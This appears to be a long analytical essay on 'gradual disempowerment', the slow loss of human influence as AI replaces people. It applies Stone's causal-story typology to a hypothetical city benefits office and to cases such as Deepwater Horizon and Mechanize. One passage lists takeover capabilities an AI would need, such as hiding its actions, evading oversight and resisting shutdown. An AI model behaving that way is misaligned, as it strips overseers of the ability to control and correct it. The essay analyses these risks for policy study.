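# Causal stories and policy narratives for AI harms that have no villain

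## How people could lose control to AI with no one to blame

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state that results when AI replaces people step by step, without a takeover or a plot. The term entered AI research in January 2025. Later that year, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) defended the idea in *Position* at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences. By October 2026, the idea had reached general news readers through CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, whose full headline includes the words "may be the hardest to stop".

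Part of the difficulty is political. Voters and legislators usually learn about a harm as a story in which somebody did something to somebody else, and political scientists have studied for decades how such stories influence governments. It is hard to tell that kind of story about a harm that results from thousands of ordinary decisions, most of them defensible.

### Why institutions serve people, and how AI could change that

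Kulveit and colleagues begin by asking why economies, governments and cultures serve human beings as well as they do. Part of the answer is explicit control, since people vote, sue and choose what to buy. The rest is that these systems depend on people, so they can serve people well even if those in charge have no goodwill. A firm needs workers, so it has to offer terms that workers will accept. A government needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, any of whom can withhold cooperation. A song or a political idea spreads only if people like it enough to repeat it.

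AI weakens the dependence. Once a machine does the work better or more cheaply, the firm has no reason to bargain with the worker. Votes and laws remain, but much of their force came from the fact that those in charge could not do without everyone else. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, summarises the expected losses by domain. In the economy, people lose their jobs and also their part in economic decisions. In culture, a flood of AI-generated content changes which ideas survive, and some of that content may exploit human weaknesses. In politics, AI runs an effective bureaucracy that leaves citizens no real way to take part. (The critique also objects that such accounts take uninterrupted technical progress for granted.)

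*Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI by the token (the small unit of text that a language model processes), points to rentier states, whose governments live off resource income such as oil instead of their citizens' work and so have less reason to look after them. A government that drew most of its revenue from AI capital would be in the same situation. The paper says most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong for the two Gulf states. The mechanism still holds, though, because people can be comfortable and have no say in how they are governed. Saudi citizens receive public jobs and subsidies out of oil money, but they cannot vote their government out.

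Each loss also worsens the others and makes them harder to reverse. Firms that profit from automation gain money for lobbying, and a government that relies less on wage taxes has less reason to resist them. Voters who wanted to slow the process would need a government that responds to them and a public debate that they still shape, but both are eroding at the same time.

Some people will try to stop handing decisions to AI, but on this argument they will lose ground to those who don't. A company that keeps humans in charge of its decisions pays more and moves more slowly than its rival, and a country that holds back worries about its neighbours. After a few rounds of this competition, the people still in a position to decide are mostly those who delegated. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants in practice, adds an intermediate stage. Before workers compete with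 autonomous AI, they will probably compete with other workers who have AI assistants. If the assisted workers win on efficiency while their output drifts from the values that people working alone would have expressed, important work will drift from those values too, even though it is still done in a human's name.

Gradual disempowerment does not require a hostile AI, unlike the sudden takeover that dominates news coverage. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists what an AI would need to become much better at to take over, including long-term autonomous planning, hiding its actions, evading oversight and resisting shutdown. Gradual disempowerment requires only AI that does its job well. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's co-authors, argued in an August 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin that people could lose control of the future even if every AI system faithfully followed its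 operator's goals. He put the chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100 at 70–80%, a high estimate that reflects his personal judgement.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which sorts AI risks by their features, classes gradual loss of control as unintentional and as the work of many agents. Its causal chain starts with generally capable AI, which most people would welcome. The AI then displaces human labour, and people end up losing autonomy.

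### Accident, misuse and structure

Analysts of AI risk used to sort harms into misuse and accidents. Misuse means people using AI for bad ends, such as faking a video of a politician. Accidents happen when systems behave in unintended ways, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that analysts who use this division look only at the last step before the harm and miss how a technology can change the situation in which everybody makes decisions. They called the missing perspective structural.

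Their example is the European railway system before the First World War. The railways worked as their designers intended and nobody misused them, but their interlocking timetables made mobilisation fast and all-or-nothing. According to a prominent interpretation that historians still debate, this helped turn a crisis among mostly defensive states into a general war.

In practice, each perspective recommends a different change. Someone worried about misuse tries to stop the malicious person, and someone worried about accidents wants a more careful engineer. Zwetsloot and Dafoe assume that, in many situations, changing one agent's behaviour would leave the level of risk about the same. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set the snow moving.

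A structural harm arises from incentives and the interacting choices of many actors, and would persist if any one of them were replaced. The replacement test is to imagine another person or firm in the same position, under the same pressures. If the harm would recur, it is structural; otherwise there is probably a culprit, meaning an actor that is in fact responsible, whatever anyone says.

Real cases can have both individual and structural causes. When an Uber self-driving car killed someone in early 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators then established that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly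 thinking of cutting the unit. Another team under the same pressure might well have done the same, so the case is at least partly structural. This comparison with another team shows where a remedy would have to act, but it does not clear the engineers or settle how much blame each person deserves.

The vocabulary also has implications for blame. In a comment on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah noted that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. To him, "structural" suggests that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. If he is right, describing gradual disempowerment as "structural", the most accurate label for it, also implies that no one in particular is to blame.

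### A benefits office over six years

In a hypothetical case, a city office decides who receives housing and disability benefits. It has forty caseworkers, a long backlog and a budget that does not grow.

- **Year 1.** The office buys software that summarises files and drafts letters. Caseworkers decide as before, only faster.
- **Year 2.** The software starts to recommend decisions. Caseworkers accept most of the recommendations, because most of them are right.
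- **Year 3.** Simple approvals go out without a human reading them. As caseworkers retire, the manager leaves their posts vacant.
- **Year 4.** Refusals go out the same way unless a caseworker objects within two days. The national finance ministry, which pays much of the bill, notices the savings and sets every city's grant at the cost of an automated office.
- **Year 5.** The software takes over first appeals and settles them in minutes. Six caseworkers remain, and they mostly answer complaints.
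- **Year 6.** After protests from residents, the council votes to treat carers with irregular incomes more generously. Almost nothing changes. The software weighs hundreds of signals from past cases, and the remaining staff cannot tell which of them stand in for irregular income. A rebuilt system would cost more than the grant allows, and so would a return to caseworkers.

Every step saved money. Suppose also that the office now makes fewer errors on average than it did with forty caseworkers, so nobody can dismiss the project as a botched computer system. Residents can still appeal and councillors can still vote, but neither changes who gets paid.

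| Actor | What it wanted | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Software firm | Contract renewals and a product that worked | Offered one more function each year |
| Office manager | A shorter backlog within the budget | Bought each function and left posts vacant |
| City council | Prompt payments without a tax rise | Approved the savings every year |
| Finance ministry | Lower spending across all cities | Tied grants to the cost of automated offices |
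| Residents | Quick and correct payments | Welcomed the faster decisions until some went against them |

We can apply the replacement test to each actor in turn. A new manager would inherit the same backlog and budget. If the firm went bankrupt, a competitor would sell the city something similar. A council with a different majority would still have to balance its budget, and a neighbouring city that kept its caseworkers would run a deficit from year 4 onwards. The ministry is the hardest case, because its grant formula did more than anything else to prevent a reversal. A different minister with the same instruction to cut spending would probably have written much the same formula. Rewriting the formula would help a great deal, but that would change the rules everyone acts under, whoever is minister.

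*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of routes to civilisational catastrophe, calls this pattern "accumulated delegation": formal authority persists while effective influence disappears. For the disempowerment to be permanent, people must also have lost, for good, every realistic means of restoring their influence. The city does not meet this second condition, because parliament could raise the grant and another city could lend experienced caseworkers, provided some city still employed any. What happened at the office is a small, reversible part of what Kulveit and colleagues fear, and it stays reversible only as long as people have not lost influence over the surrounding institutions in the same way.

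### Why a bad condition is not yet a political problem

Whether anyone repairs the office depends on whether the problem reaches the policy agenda, the short list of issues to which officials are paying serious attention at a given time. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026), a review of the research, explains that the list is short because attention and money are limited. Much of that research builds on the political scientist John Kingdon, who held that an issue gets its chance when officials recognise a problem at the same time as someone has a workable proposal ready and the political mood is favourable. Such moments are brief and often begin with a focusing event, a sudden and visible incident that draws public and official attention to a problem. Even a disaster may fail to create such a moment, though it is more likely to do so when its causes and harms are clear and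 organised groups are ready to use it.

The benefits office had no such event, only six budget years that each looked like good news. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) extends this pattern to a whole society in a scenario set around 2049. Officials rush relief to whichever sector is visibly collapsing, while people's slow loss of any economic role gets no attention. Elections still take place, and representatives ratify what the algorithms recommend. This scenario is speculation, not evidence, but it is what we would expect from the agenda research.

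The kind of harm also matters. Signé reports a 2024 study in which Schiff compared public attention to AI on social media with the agenda of the US Congress. Public attention influenced policymakers when the discussion was about the economics of AI, but not when it was about ethics. This suggests that the loss of thirty-four caseworker jobs is more likely to get policymakers' attention than the council's loss of influence, although the loss of influence is the larger one.

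People put up with many harms, even severe ones, that they regard as bad luck or as a normal part of life. Guber and Bosso (2012), in *Issue Framing, Agenda-Setting, and Environmental Discourse*, draw on the political scientist Deborah Stone, who sorted explanations of harm into four types of "causal story". By her standard, a difficulty becomes a public problem once people see it as "caused by human actions and amenable to human intervention". Guber and Bosso take their examples from the American environmental movement. Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962) attributed the damage to plants and animals to pollution and the overuse of insecticides. In the late 1970s, activists at Love Canal in Niagara Falls refused to accept birth defects as chance and traced them to toxic waste in the landfill beneath their homes.

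The benefits office easily meets the first half of Stone's standard, since people made every decision that led to year 6. It falls short on the second half, because nobody can say whom to stop. A campaigner could solve that by supplying a villain, a person or organization to blame for the harm, whether or not the blame is deserved. The software firm is the obvious choice because it has a name, a headquarters and a profit. But a city that drove it out would probably sign with a competitor before the next budget. Can a harm like this win political action without a villain? If someone supplies one, how much do the accuracy of the story and the resulting remedy suffer?

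## Stone's four causal stories and how a harm is moved between them

To make the software firm the villain in the benefits office case, a campaigner would have to change what people believe caused the harm. Deborah Stone's typology of causal stories describes how such changes work. She set it out in "Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas" (Political Science Quarterly, 1989) and in a textbook that she has revised several times since 1988. She defines a causal story as an account of a problem's cause that also identifies who is responsible and who should act.

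In the third edition of *Policy Paradox*, Stone (2012) sorts these stories by whether anyone guided the action that led to the harm and whether anyone intended the consequences. The table applies both criteria to one kind of harm, a flood.

| | Consequences intended | Consequences unintended |
|---|---|---|
| **Action unguided** | **Mechanical cause.** A spillway opens automatically at a preset water level and floods a village, as its designers planned, so that a city stays dry. | **Accidental cause.** A storm drops more rain than the river can carry. |
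| **Action guided** | **Intentional cause.** Officials blow up a levee to save a city, knowing that the water will cover the farms behind it. | **Inadvertent cause.** A developer drains a marsh to build houses, and the river's overflow has nowhere else to go. |

The levee example comes from April 1927, when Louisiana officials dynamited a levee below New Orleans to protect the city and flooded two rural parishes. They had nothing against the residents and promised them compensation. The flood still belongs in the intentional cell, because the officials knew the parishes would flood and went ahead.

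The inadvertent cell covers the widest range of cases of the four, including side effects that nobody could have foreseen, ignorance that a little effort would have corrected, and carelessness. *Developing Causal Stories*, a chapter in a public administration textbook, gives the example of the No Child Left Behind Act of 2001, an American law meant to close achievement gaps between pupils. Because the law emphasised reading and maths, schools pushed art, history and music aside. How much blame its sponsors deserve depends on whether they should have foreseen this, which we can't tell just from classing the effect as inadvertent.

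Stone calls a cause mechanical when somebody's will is carried out through an intermediary that has no say in the matter, such as a machine that works as designed or a person who only follows orders. The label is misleading because in everyday speech a mechanical cause is a broken part. *Developing Causal Stories* correctly includes officials who apply a policy to the letter instead of using their discretion. But it also includes Hawaii's false missile alert of 2018, because officials blamed the slow correction on a flaw in the alert system. A flaw doesn't carry out anybody's will, so the cause was accidental if the system broke down, or inadvertent if its designers never considered how to withdraw an alert. The distinction matters because an investigator looks for the fault after a breakdown, but for whoever gave the instruction when the cause is mechanical.

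### From a condition to a claim on somebody

Suppose houses beside a drained marsh flood every few years, and the residents blame the rain. They will rebuild and perhaps buy better insurance, but they won't ask much of the council. Then a local engineer shows that the river reaches the houses only because the marsh was drained. The water is no deeper than before, but the residents can now see the flooding as a problem that people caused and could prevent.

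That change lets the residents blame the developer and demand that it stop building, build differently, pay for the damage or face prosecution. The engineer and the planning office can say that they know how to prevent the next flood, which gives them a claim to money and authority. Households in other towns where the same firm built may discover that they share an opponent, and can form an alliance. As long as everyone blamed the rain, the planning rules and anyone who profited from them were safe.

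So nobody in the dispute is neutral, not even the engineer, who stands to gain a budget. Stone concludes that political conflicts over causes are "fights about the possibility of control and the assignment of responsibility". *Defining, Explaining and Testing the Role of Focusing Events in Policy Change* (Warnement, 2015) quotes the passage at length from the 2002 edition. In the same passage, Stone makes the stronger claim that causal theories in politics are neither right nor wrong.

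The stronger claim is hard to accept as it stands, since the marsh either held back the river or it didn't. *Get those voices at the table!* (van Ostaijen and Jhagroe, 2015) is an interview in which Stone responds to a critic who had accused her of moral relativism. She says she was challenging categories that most policy analysts take for granted, such as what gets counted in a statistic. She doubts there is a moral standard everybody could accept, but she is willing to call other people wrong and argue with them. This is a reasonable answer about values, but it doesn't settle the factual question. A story can win the political fight and still be false about the river, and if the developer didn't cause the flooding, bankrupting it won't protect anyone from the next flood. That is the main danger for harms without a culprit. Stone's typology is best read as a description of how people argue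 about causes. Deciding whether they are right takes separate evidence, such as the replacement test applied to the benefits office.

### How accusers and accused move a harm

Reformers usually start with a harm that people regard as fate and try to move it out of the accidental cell, as the lawyer Crystal Eastman did for workplace injuries in 1910. At first they can often move it only as far as inadvertence, where the harm is seen as the unfortunate result of somebody's actions. That may win a new rule but seldom makes people angry, so reformers have a reason to keep pushing towards intent.

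Whether a harm moves from inadvertent to intentional depends mostly on what the accused knew. *Developing Causal Stories* lists cigarette manufacturers under intentional causes because they kept selling after they had received evidence that cigarettes were harmful. Proof of this knowledge changed the story but not the harm to smokers, which is why campaigners and lawyers fight so hard over internal memos. They can also move a harm out of the mechanical cell by showing that a clerk's refusals or a machine's decisions follow somebody's instructions, so that what looked like routine is seen as policy.

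Newspapers can also move a harm from one causal story to another over decades, without a campaign directing them. *Measles, Media and Memory* uses Stone's typology to trace measles coverage in two American newspapers with different politics. Soon after the vaccine arrived, reporters treated the disease as an accident of nature that people could now avoid. Later they blamed people who did not understand vaccination, and politicians who cut budgets without realising that disease would spread. In the final phase they blamed individuals who deliberately spread or believed misinformation. Stone had associated inadvertent stories with liberals and intentional ones with conservatives, but both papers printed both kinds. Even as reporters increasingly blamed individuals, the federal government expanded its role in overseeing and providing vaccination, and states gave local authorities more power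 to require it.

The accused want to move the harm in the other direction, and their defences have a rough order of preference. The best is that the harm was an accident, like a storm, for which nobody is responsible. If that fails, they can concede that somebody caused the harm but blame somebody else, such as a supplier, the regulator or the victims. If that fails too, they can admit that they acted but plead that nobody could have foreseen the side effects. This last defence concedes that their own decisions led to the harm, but it still protects them from the accusation that they caused it knowingly, unless a document shows that they did.

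Stone uses the Deepwater Horizon oil spill to show how one event can pass through several cells. The Deepwater Horizon was a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico that BP leased from its owner, Transocean. In April 2010 the well blew out, killing eleven workers, and oil poured into the sea for almost three months. Within two weeks Rick Perry, the governor of Texas, had suggested that it might be an act of God. BP's chief executive, Tony Hayward, said on television that it was not BP's accident, because the rig, the equipment and the crew were Transocean's. At a Senate hearing in May, BP blamed Transocean's blowout preventer, the device that should have sealed the well. Transocean pointed to the cement that a contractor, Halliburton, had pumped into it. Halliburton answered that it had followed BP's plan, which is half of a mechanical story: a company that only carried out instructions. (The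 other half is missing, since nobody thought that BP wanted a blowout.)

The story then moved towards intent. In January 2011 a presidential commission blamed a series of avoidable mistakes by all three companies and noted that many of their risky decisions had saved time and money. In Stone's terms, this is carelessness, a kind of inadvertent cause. In 2014, two years after her book came out, a federal judge ruled that BP had acted with gross negligence and wilful misconduct. That finding raised the maximum civil penalty under the Clean Water Act from $1,100 to $4,300 for every barrel spilled, although the facts of April 2010 were the same under either description.

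Climate change moves some harms out of the accidental cell. Weather is the standard example of something that nobody guides, and a flood after heavy rain used to be the clearest case of bad luck. Stone observes in the 2012 edition that once human activity alters the climate, nature becomes partly a human responsibility. Scientists can now estimate how much likelier warming made a particular heatwave, which weakens the defence that it was pure accident. The heatwave no longer belongs in the accidental cell, but it doesn't fit comfortably in the other three either, because the emitters number in the billions, most of them were heating a house or driving to work, and the heatwave would have happened without any one of them.

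### Complex causes

Stone also distinguishes three kinds of complex causes, which explain harms in which no single actor controls the outcome.

Explanations by complex systems draw on *Normal Accidents* (1984), by the sociologist Charles Perrow. Perrow studied nuclear plants, chemical works and other systems in which small failures, each with a backup, can combine in ways nobody expected. He called the resulting disasters "normal" because the design of such a system makes them inevitable, even if they are rare. He opens with the example of a missed job interview. The coffee pot cracks, so you are late and rush out without your keys. You have lent the spare key to a friend, the neighbour's car has broken down, and a labour dispute has stopped the buses, so no taxis are available. Each failure is trivial, and on most mornings one of the backups would have worked, so it makes little sense to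 ask which failure was the real cause.

Institutional explanations attribute a problem to large organisations whose habits outlast the people in them. Weapons programmes, for example, run over budget under one defence minister after another because the armed forces want the best equipment, contractors bid low to win the work and legislators protect jobs in their districts.

Historical explanations concern social patterns that reproduce themselves. The people who could end such a pattern benefit from it, while those it harms depend on it for a living or no longer believe it can change. For example, a mining valley can stay poor for generations if its only employer also owns the houses.

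Stone argues that all of these complex causes work much like accidents in politics. Nobody looks guilty, because an accident has no author and a complex cause has so many that none of them seems to be in control. Campaigners also have no one to target, since there is no one to sue and no office that could end the harm by issuing an order. Social scientists like such explanations, but Stone thinks that politicians and the public have little use for them.

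The 1989 article and the 2012 book do not differ on this point. Stone told van Ostaijen and Jhagroe that the 2012 edition was "a wholesale revision", with new theories and political concerns in every chapter, but that she had kept the theoretical framework. The additions include the oil spill and climate change. They put some strain on the framework, since governments have passed many climate laws even though climate change has as complex a cause as any problem on their agenda.

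### When complexity stops action, and when it doesn't

If complex causes work like accidents, people accused of a harm should tend to cite them. Petticrew, Katikireddi and colleagues (2017), in *Nothing can be done until everything is done*, found many appeals to complexity in the public statements of alcohol, food, soft drinks and gambling companies. Drinks producers sent 37 submissions to the World Health Organization about its global alcohol strategy. In 20 of them they called the problem complex, and in 25 they argued against "one-size-fits-all" solutions. When two New York teenagers sued McDonald's in 2002 over their obesity, the company argued successfully that obesity has many causes and that the plaintiffs had to rule out the others. *A comparative study of industry responses to government consultations* found that British alcohol and gambling firms made similar arguments. Gambling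 firms more often said that there were too many causes to blame the industry, while alcohol firms more often said that population-wide measures were too simple.

This is good evidence that companies expect complexity to protect them, but weaker evidence that it does, because Petticrew and colleagues looked for examples of the argument and did not measure its effect. Their examples also suggest a correction to Stone, since people can blame the victims of a complex problem when no one else is obviously responsible. After saying that the problem is too complex for regulation, the companies usually recommend education and personal responsibility, which are simple solutions. The betting company Gala Coral, for example, said that problem gambling is complex and "about the person not the specific product".

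Governments sometimes do the same without a company prompting them. The UK Government Office for Science sponsored the Foresight report on obesity, which mapped the social, economic, commercial, clinical and behavioural causes in detail. According to *Causal narratives in public health*, policymakers largely ignored the map and went on encouraging people to make healthier choices, with some help from a responsible food industry.

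An experiment on American health care gives some idea of how ordinary people respond. For *Participatory Research to Build Narrative Power*, Murad, Medero and colleagues (2026) worked with a community organising group in Colorado to write two stories about the health care system, one about how complex it is and one about how unaffordable it is. They randomly assigned 1,587 people to read one of these stories, a version of the dominant story about American health care, or nothing. The dominant story led people to blame individuals for poor health and made them less motivated to act. The organisers' stories could shift blame towards outside causes and prompt some kinds of collective action. This result is hard to count for or against Stone, though, because the complexity story was about a system that patients find hard to navigate rather than a harm that nobody controls, and most Americans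 can name an insurer they are angry with.

Britain's tax on sugary drinks, the Soft Drinks Industry Levy, is the best counterexample in the obesity debate. The government announced it in 2016. *Parliamentary reaction to the announcement and implementation of the UK Soft Drinks Industry Levy* analyses the debates from 2016 to 2020. The most common theme was the complexity of obesity, including the argument that one policy cannot solve it, but the levy still came into force in 2018. Manufacturers paid nothing on drinks with less than 5 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres, so many of them changed their recipes. By February 2019, the share of drinks with enough sugar to incur the levy had fallen by 33.8%.

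These debates cannot show that a complex story would have put obesity on the agenda, because the government had already announced the levy when they began. A supporter of the levy might also say "one policy cannot solve it" when asking for more measures. But members of parliament plainly could discuss complex causes year after year without giving up on the tax.

This was possible because explaining a problem and preventing it are separate tasks. *Causal narratives in public health* argues that the causes that matter for prevention may be very different from those that explain how a disease arose. A minister who wanted people to consume less sugar needed only one contributing cause that was large, measurable and taxable, not the whole Foresight map. Petticrew and colleagues call the assumption that complex problems need complex solutions the "complexity fallacy". Lung cancer also has complex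 causes, but most cases occur in smokers, and governments acted on tobacco without waiting for a full account of the rest.

This suggests a narrower version of Stone's claim. A complex cause stalls action when the people telling the story cannot name anything that someone with authority could change. If they can, an audience may accept that nobody controls the whole and still demand that somebody fix a part. The change does not require finding someone to blame. For example, a drinks company did not have to admit wrongdoing when it lowered the sugar in its drinks.

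The Deepwater Horizon spill also had complex causes. Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017), in the *Introduction* to a book on regulation after disasters, place it alongside the financial panic of 2008 among crises whose causes lie in interconnected social and technological systems. One of those causes was institutional. The federal agency that regulated the safety of offshore drilling also collected the government's revenue from it, so it had a reason to keep the oil flowing. That arrangement was decades old and no individual's doing, yet the interior secretary ordered the agency's break-up within a month of the blowout. He had the authority to do it, and the remedy was easy to explain. Eleven people had also died, nobody had managed to stop the leak, and the public was furious with BP. It is hard to know whether he would have acted on the conflict of interest alone, but it had existed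 for years and nobody had broken up the agency.

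## Which causal story fits gradual disempowerment

After the Deepwater Horizon spill, the interior secretary could act because one cause of a complex disaster was an arrangement he had the power to change. Whether anyone can do the same about gradual disempowerment depends on which causal story is true of it, since each story has its own culprit (or none) and its own remedy. The benefits office is a small enough example to test every story on. In year 6 the city council voted to treat carers more generously and almost nothing changed, for which Stone's typology allows five explanations.

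| Causal story | Claim | Facts that would make it true | Who is responsible | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Accidental** | Automation happened to the city, like bad weather | Nobody took a decision that led to year 6 | Nobody | Relief payments for carers |
| **Mechanical** | The software refuses carers because somebody wants it to | An instruction that the software carries out | Whoever gave the instruction | A new instruction |
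| **Inadvertent** | Everyone wanted savings and nobody saw where they led | People who would have decided differently if they had known | Those who should have looked ahead | Warnings and impact studies |
| **Intentional** | Somebody wanted the council to lose control, or knew that it would and went ahead | A memo or a warning that proves it | That person or firm | Dismissal, damages or a ban |
| **Complex** | Budgets, competition and retirements together left no way back | The same result with other people in every post | Nobody in particular | New rules for everyone, such as a grant that pays cities to keep caseworkers |

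### Accident, ignorance or the rules of the game

Every step from year 1 to year 6 was somebody's decision, so the accidental story is false in the office's case. But people do tell it about AI as a whole. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, compare humanity to a stream that follows the path of least resistance into a valley. On this view, any barriers people put in its way will only delay it. The three founded Mechanize, a startup that builds simulated workplaces where AI agents learn to do people's jobs.

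Their evidence is that inventors often arrive at the same result independently. Charles Hall and Paul Héroult both found the modern way of smelting aluminium in 1886, on opposite sides of the Atlantic, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone on the same day in 1876. This is good evidence that the telephone did not depend on Bell, but weak evidence about what societies do with an invention once they have it. Britain put its telephones under the Post Office while the United States left them mostly to a private company, and the technology did not force either choice. Likewise, even if somebody was bound to write the office's software, the finance ministry was not bound to set every city's grant at what an automated office costs to run.

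The inadvertent story fits the motives of the people in the office much better, since none of them wanted the council to lose its say. But it explains the result poorly, because knowing the outcome in advance would not have removed the pressures that led to it. Even if the manager had read a complete account of the next six years at the start of year 3, the backlog, the budget and the pressure to leave posts vacant would have been the same. The council might have tried harder to keep some caseworkers, but after year 4 it would have had to pay for them without the ministry's help.

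The complex story explains the result better. Of Stone's three kinds of complex cause, the office fits the institutional kind quite closely, because the grant formula and the purchasing routine keep operating whoever is in post. The disasters Perrow studied begin with small failures, whereas everything in the office worked.

For society as a whole, the institutional cause could become a historical one, a pattern that reproduces itself. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, who introduced the term in their January 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect companies to spend their gains from automation on influence that protects further automation. Those who could end the pattern would then benefit from it, and those it harms would become less able to object. Gradual disempowerment is therefore best classed as a complex cause, institutional at first and historical if it goes far enough.

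That classification applies only to the loss of influence. The manager left thirty-four posts in the same office vacant on purpose, so the loss of those jobs was intentional, even if nobody was dismissed. Two sides can't settle whether "the harm" was deliberate if one means the loss of jobs and the other means the council's loss of control.

### Where the mechanical story stops fitting

Stone's mechanical cause describes an AI system almost literally. *Developing Causal Stories* quotes her 2002 edition, where the category includes things without a will of their own that are "designed, programmed, or trained by humans to produce certain consequences". Developers train AI models, and employers then tell the models what to do.

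In year 3 of the benefits office, the story is true. The software approves straightforward claims because the city wants it to. The story would also be true of the refusals if the ministry had wanted to spend less on carers and had told the software firm to set its thresholds accordingly. A journalist could then have identified who was responsible by finding that instruction.

The mechanical story fails in year 6, when the council gives a new instruction and the payments stay the same. A mechanical cause requires someone's will to shape the outcome. The software still follows patterns in past cases, but the retired caseworkers who handled them never considered the council's new policy and can't change their minds about it now, so it's hard to argue that the software is carrying out their will.

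On a larger scale, there may be nobody to trace the decision back to. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI labour to become too fast, extensive and complex for people to oversee, and they mention the possibility that some AI systems will in effect own themselves. Training also gives developers looser control than programming, because they reward a model for good results without writing the rules by which it gets them. The model can therefore pick up behaviour nobody asked for, and any resulting harm would be inadvertent on the developers' part. Gradual disempowerment differs in this way from the takeover scenario, in which the intermediary becomes the villain because an AI system pursues its own aims and means to do harm.

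The mechanical story would still not fit even if AI were perfectly obedient. A hundred cities might each use software that does exactly what the council wants, which is to save money, and together leave the country with no experienced caseworkers for any city to borrow. The mechanical story explains each city's savings, but not the shortage, which no council wanted and no single council can end.

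### Inadvertent or intentional?

The boundary between inadvertent and intentional causes is the hardest to draw, partly because the definitions overlap. Inadvertent causes can include side effects that somebody foresaw, and intentional causes include harms that somebody knowingly accepted, so a side effect that people foresee, dislike and accept could count as either.

The case for calling the council's loss of control "inadvertent" rests on what the actors wanted. One test of intention is whether anyone would be disappointed if the side effect didn't occur. If the council had kept its control and the savings had stayed the same, the manager, the ministry and the councillors would all have been pleased. The software firm is harder to classify, because a city that can't go back to caseworkers is likely to remain a customer. But the firm wanted a product good enough to earn its renewals, and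 nothing in the story suggests that it set out to trap anyone.

But one can argue that ignorance has been a poor excuse since Kulveit and colleagues published their warning in January 2025. A company that reads the warning and carries on is in a similar position to the Louisiana officials who dynamited the levee in 1927.

Some companies also say that they aim to replace human work. In April 2025, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil announced in *Mechanize, Inc* that they would work towards "the full automation of the economy" as soon as possible. They measured their potential market by what workers earn, about $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide. According to Tech Newsday's *San Francisco Firm Says It Out Loud*, when asked whether automating all labour was ethical, Barnett accepted that people losing their jobs would have downsides but said that a much wealthier society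 would outweigh them.

The founders also cannot say that nobody objected. Dyos (2025), in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*, reported the backlash within a week of the launch, and *You Better Mechanize* covered the response of people who worry that AI might kill everyone. In October 2025 the founders answered with an essay that calls full automation inevitable and desirable, and ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs.

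Barnett and colleagues also defend their work in the essay, writing that the only real choice is whether to hasten the change or wait for others to start it. They are using the replacement test as an excuse, but the test doesn't settle blame. By writing "hasten", they also admit that they can affect the timing. If Mechanize brings full automation forward by two years, its founders are answerable for those two years, which governments could have used to prepare.

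Politicians have noticed such statements. *The Big Tech Oligarchs War Against Workers* (2025), a report from US senator Bernie Sanders's office, cites a Mechanize job advertisement and accuses corporations of being ready to use "artificial labor" to take advantage of workers. It also quotes Amazon telling staff that it expects AI to shrink its corporate workforce.

OpenAI is a more ambiguous case. Its 2018 charter defines artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This could be read as a plan to replace most workers, since the company exists to build such systems. But the definition describes what the systems could do, and the charter also commits OpenAI to use its influence for everyone's benefit and to avoid unduly concentrating power. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) found that the principles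 the company published this year focus less on AGI and more on power.

In *Built for broad benefit*, OpenAI's chief executive and a senior colleague, Altman and Pachocki (2026), write that "entirely automating everything" is not the future they want and that it would be dangerous. This is evidence that they don't intend to displace people altogether. But it also suggests they have foreseen the danger, which counts against the inadvertent story, and the same statement makes an automated AI researcher one of their three main goals. They also tell a complex story, in which commercial and national competition creates incentives that are hard to escape.

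So the two sides are partly talking about different people and different harms. Mechanize's founders say they intend people to lose their jobs. But none of these companies has said it aims to reduce human influence over governments and culture, and a company can accept that people will lose their jobs without accepting that they will lose that influence. Companies that know of the warning have at most accepted a risk, whereas the officials at the levee accepted a harm they knew was certain. Lawyers use "recklessness" for consciously taking a serious and unjustified risk, but Stone's typology has no cell for it. The manager of a city benefits office has probably never heard of gradual disempowerment, so "inadvertent" is still the right word for that manager's part in it.

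### What people call intentional

The public may not draw these distinctions. The best-known evidence is an experiment on side effects that somebody foresees but doesn't care about, which the philosopher Joshua Knobe reported in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language* (2003). He gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two stories at random. In both, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will raise profits. Half the participants read that it would also harm the environment, and the other half that it would help it. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about that and only wants to make as much profit as he can. The programme goes ahead and has the predicted effect.

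Of those who read about the harm, 82% said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally. Only 23% of those who read about the benefit said he had helped it intentionally, although his knowledge and indifference were the same. Knobe repeated the experiment with 42 people, using a story about a lieutenant who cares only about capturing a hill. When the lieutenant's order sent soldiers into the line of fire, 77% said he had put them there intentionally. When it took them out of the line of fire, 30% said he had done so intentionally. Across both experiments, participants gave an average of 4.8 points of blame for the harm and 1.4 points of praise for the benefit, on scales from 0 to 6.

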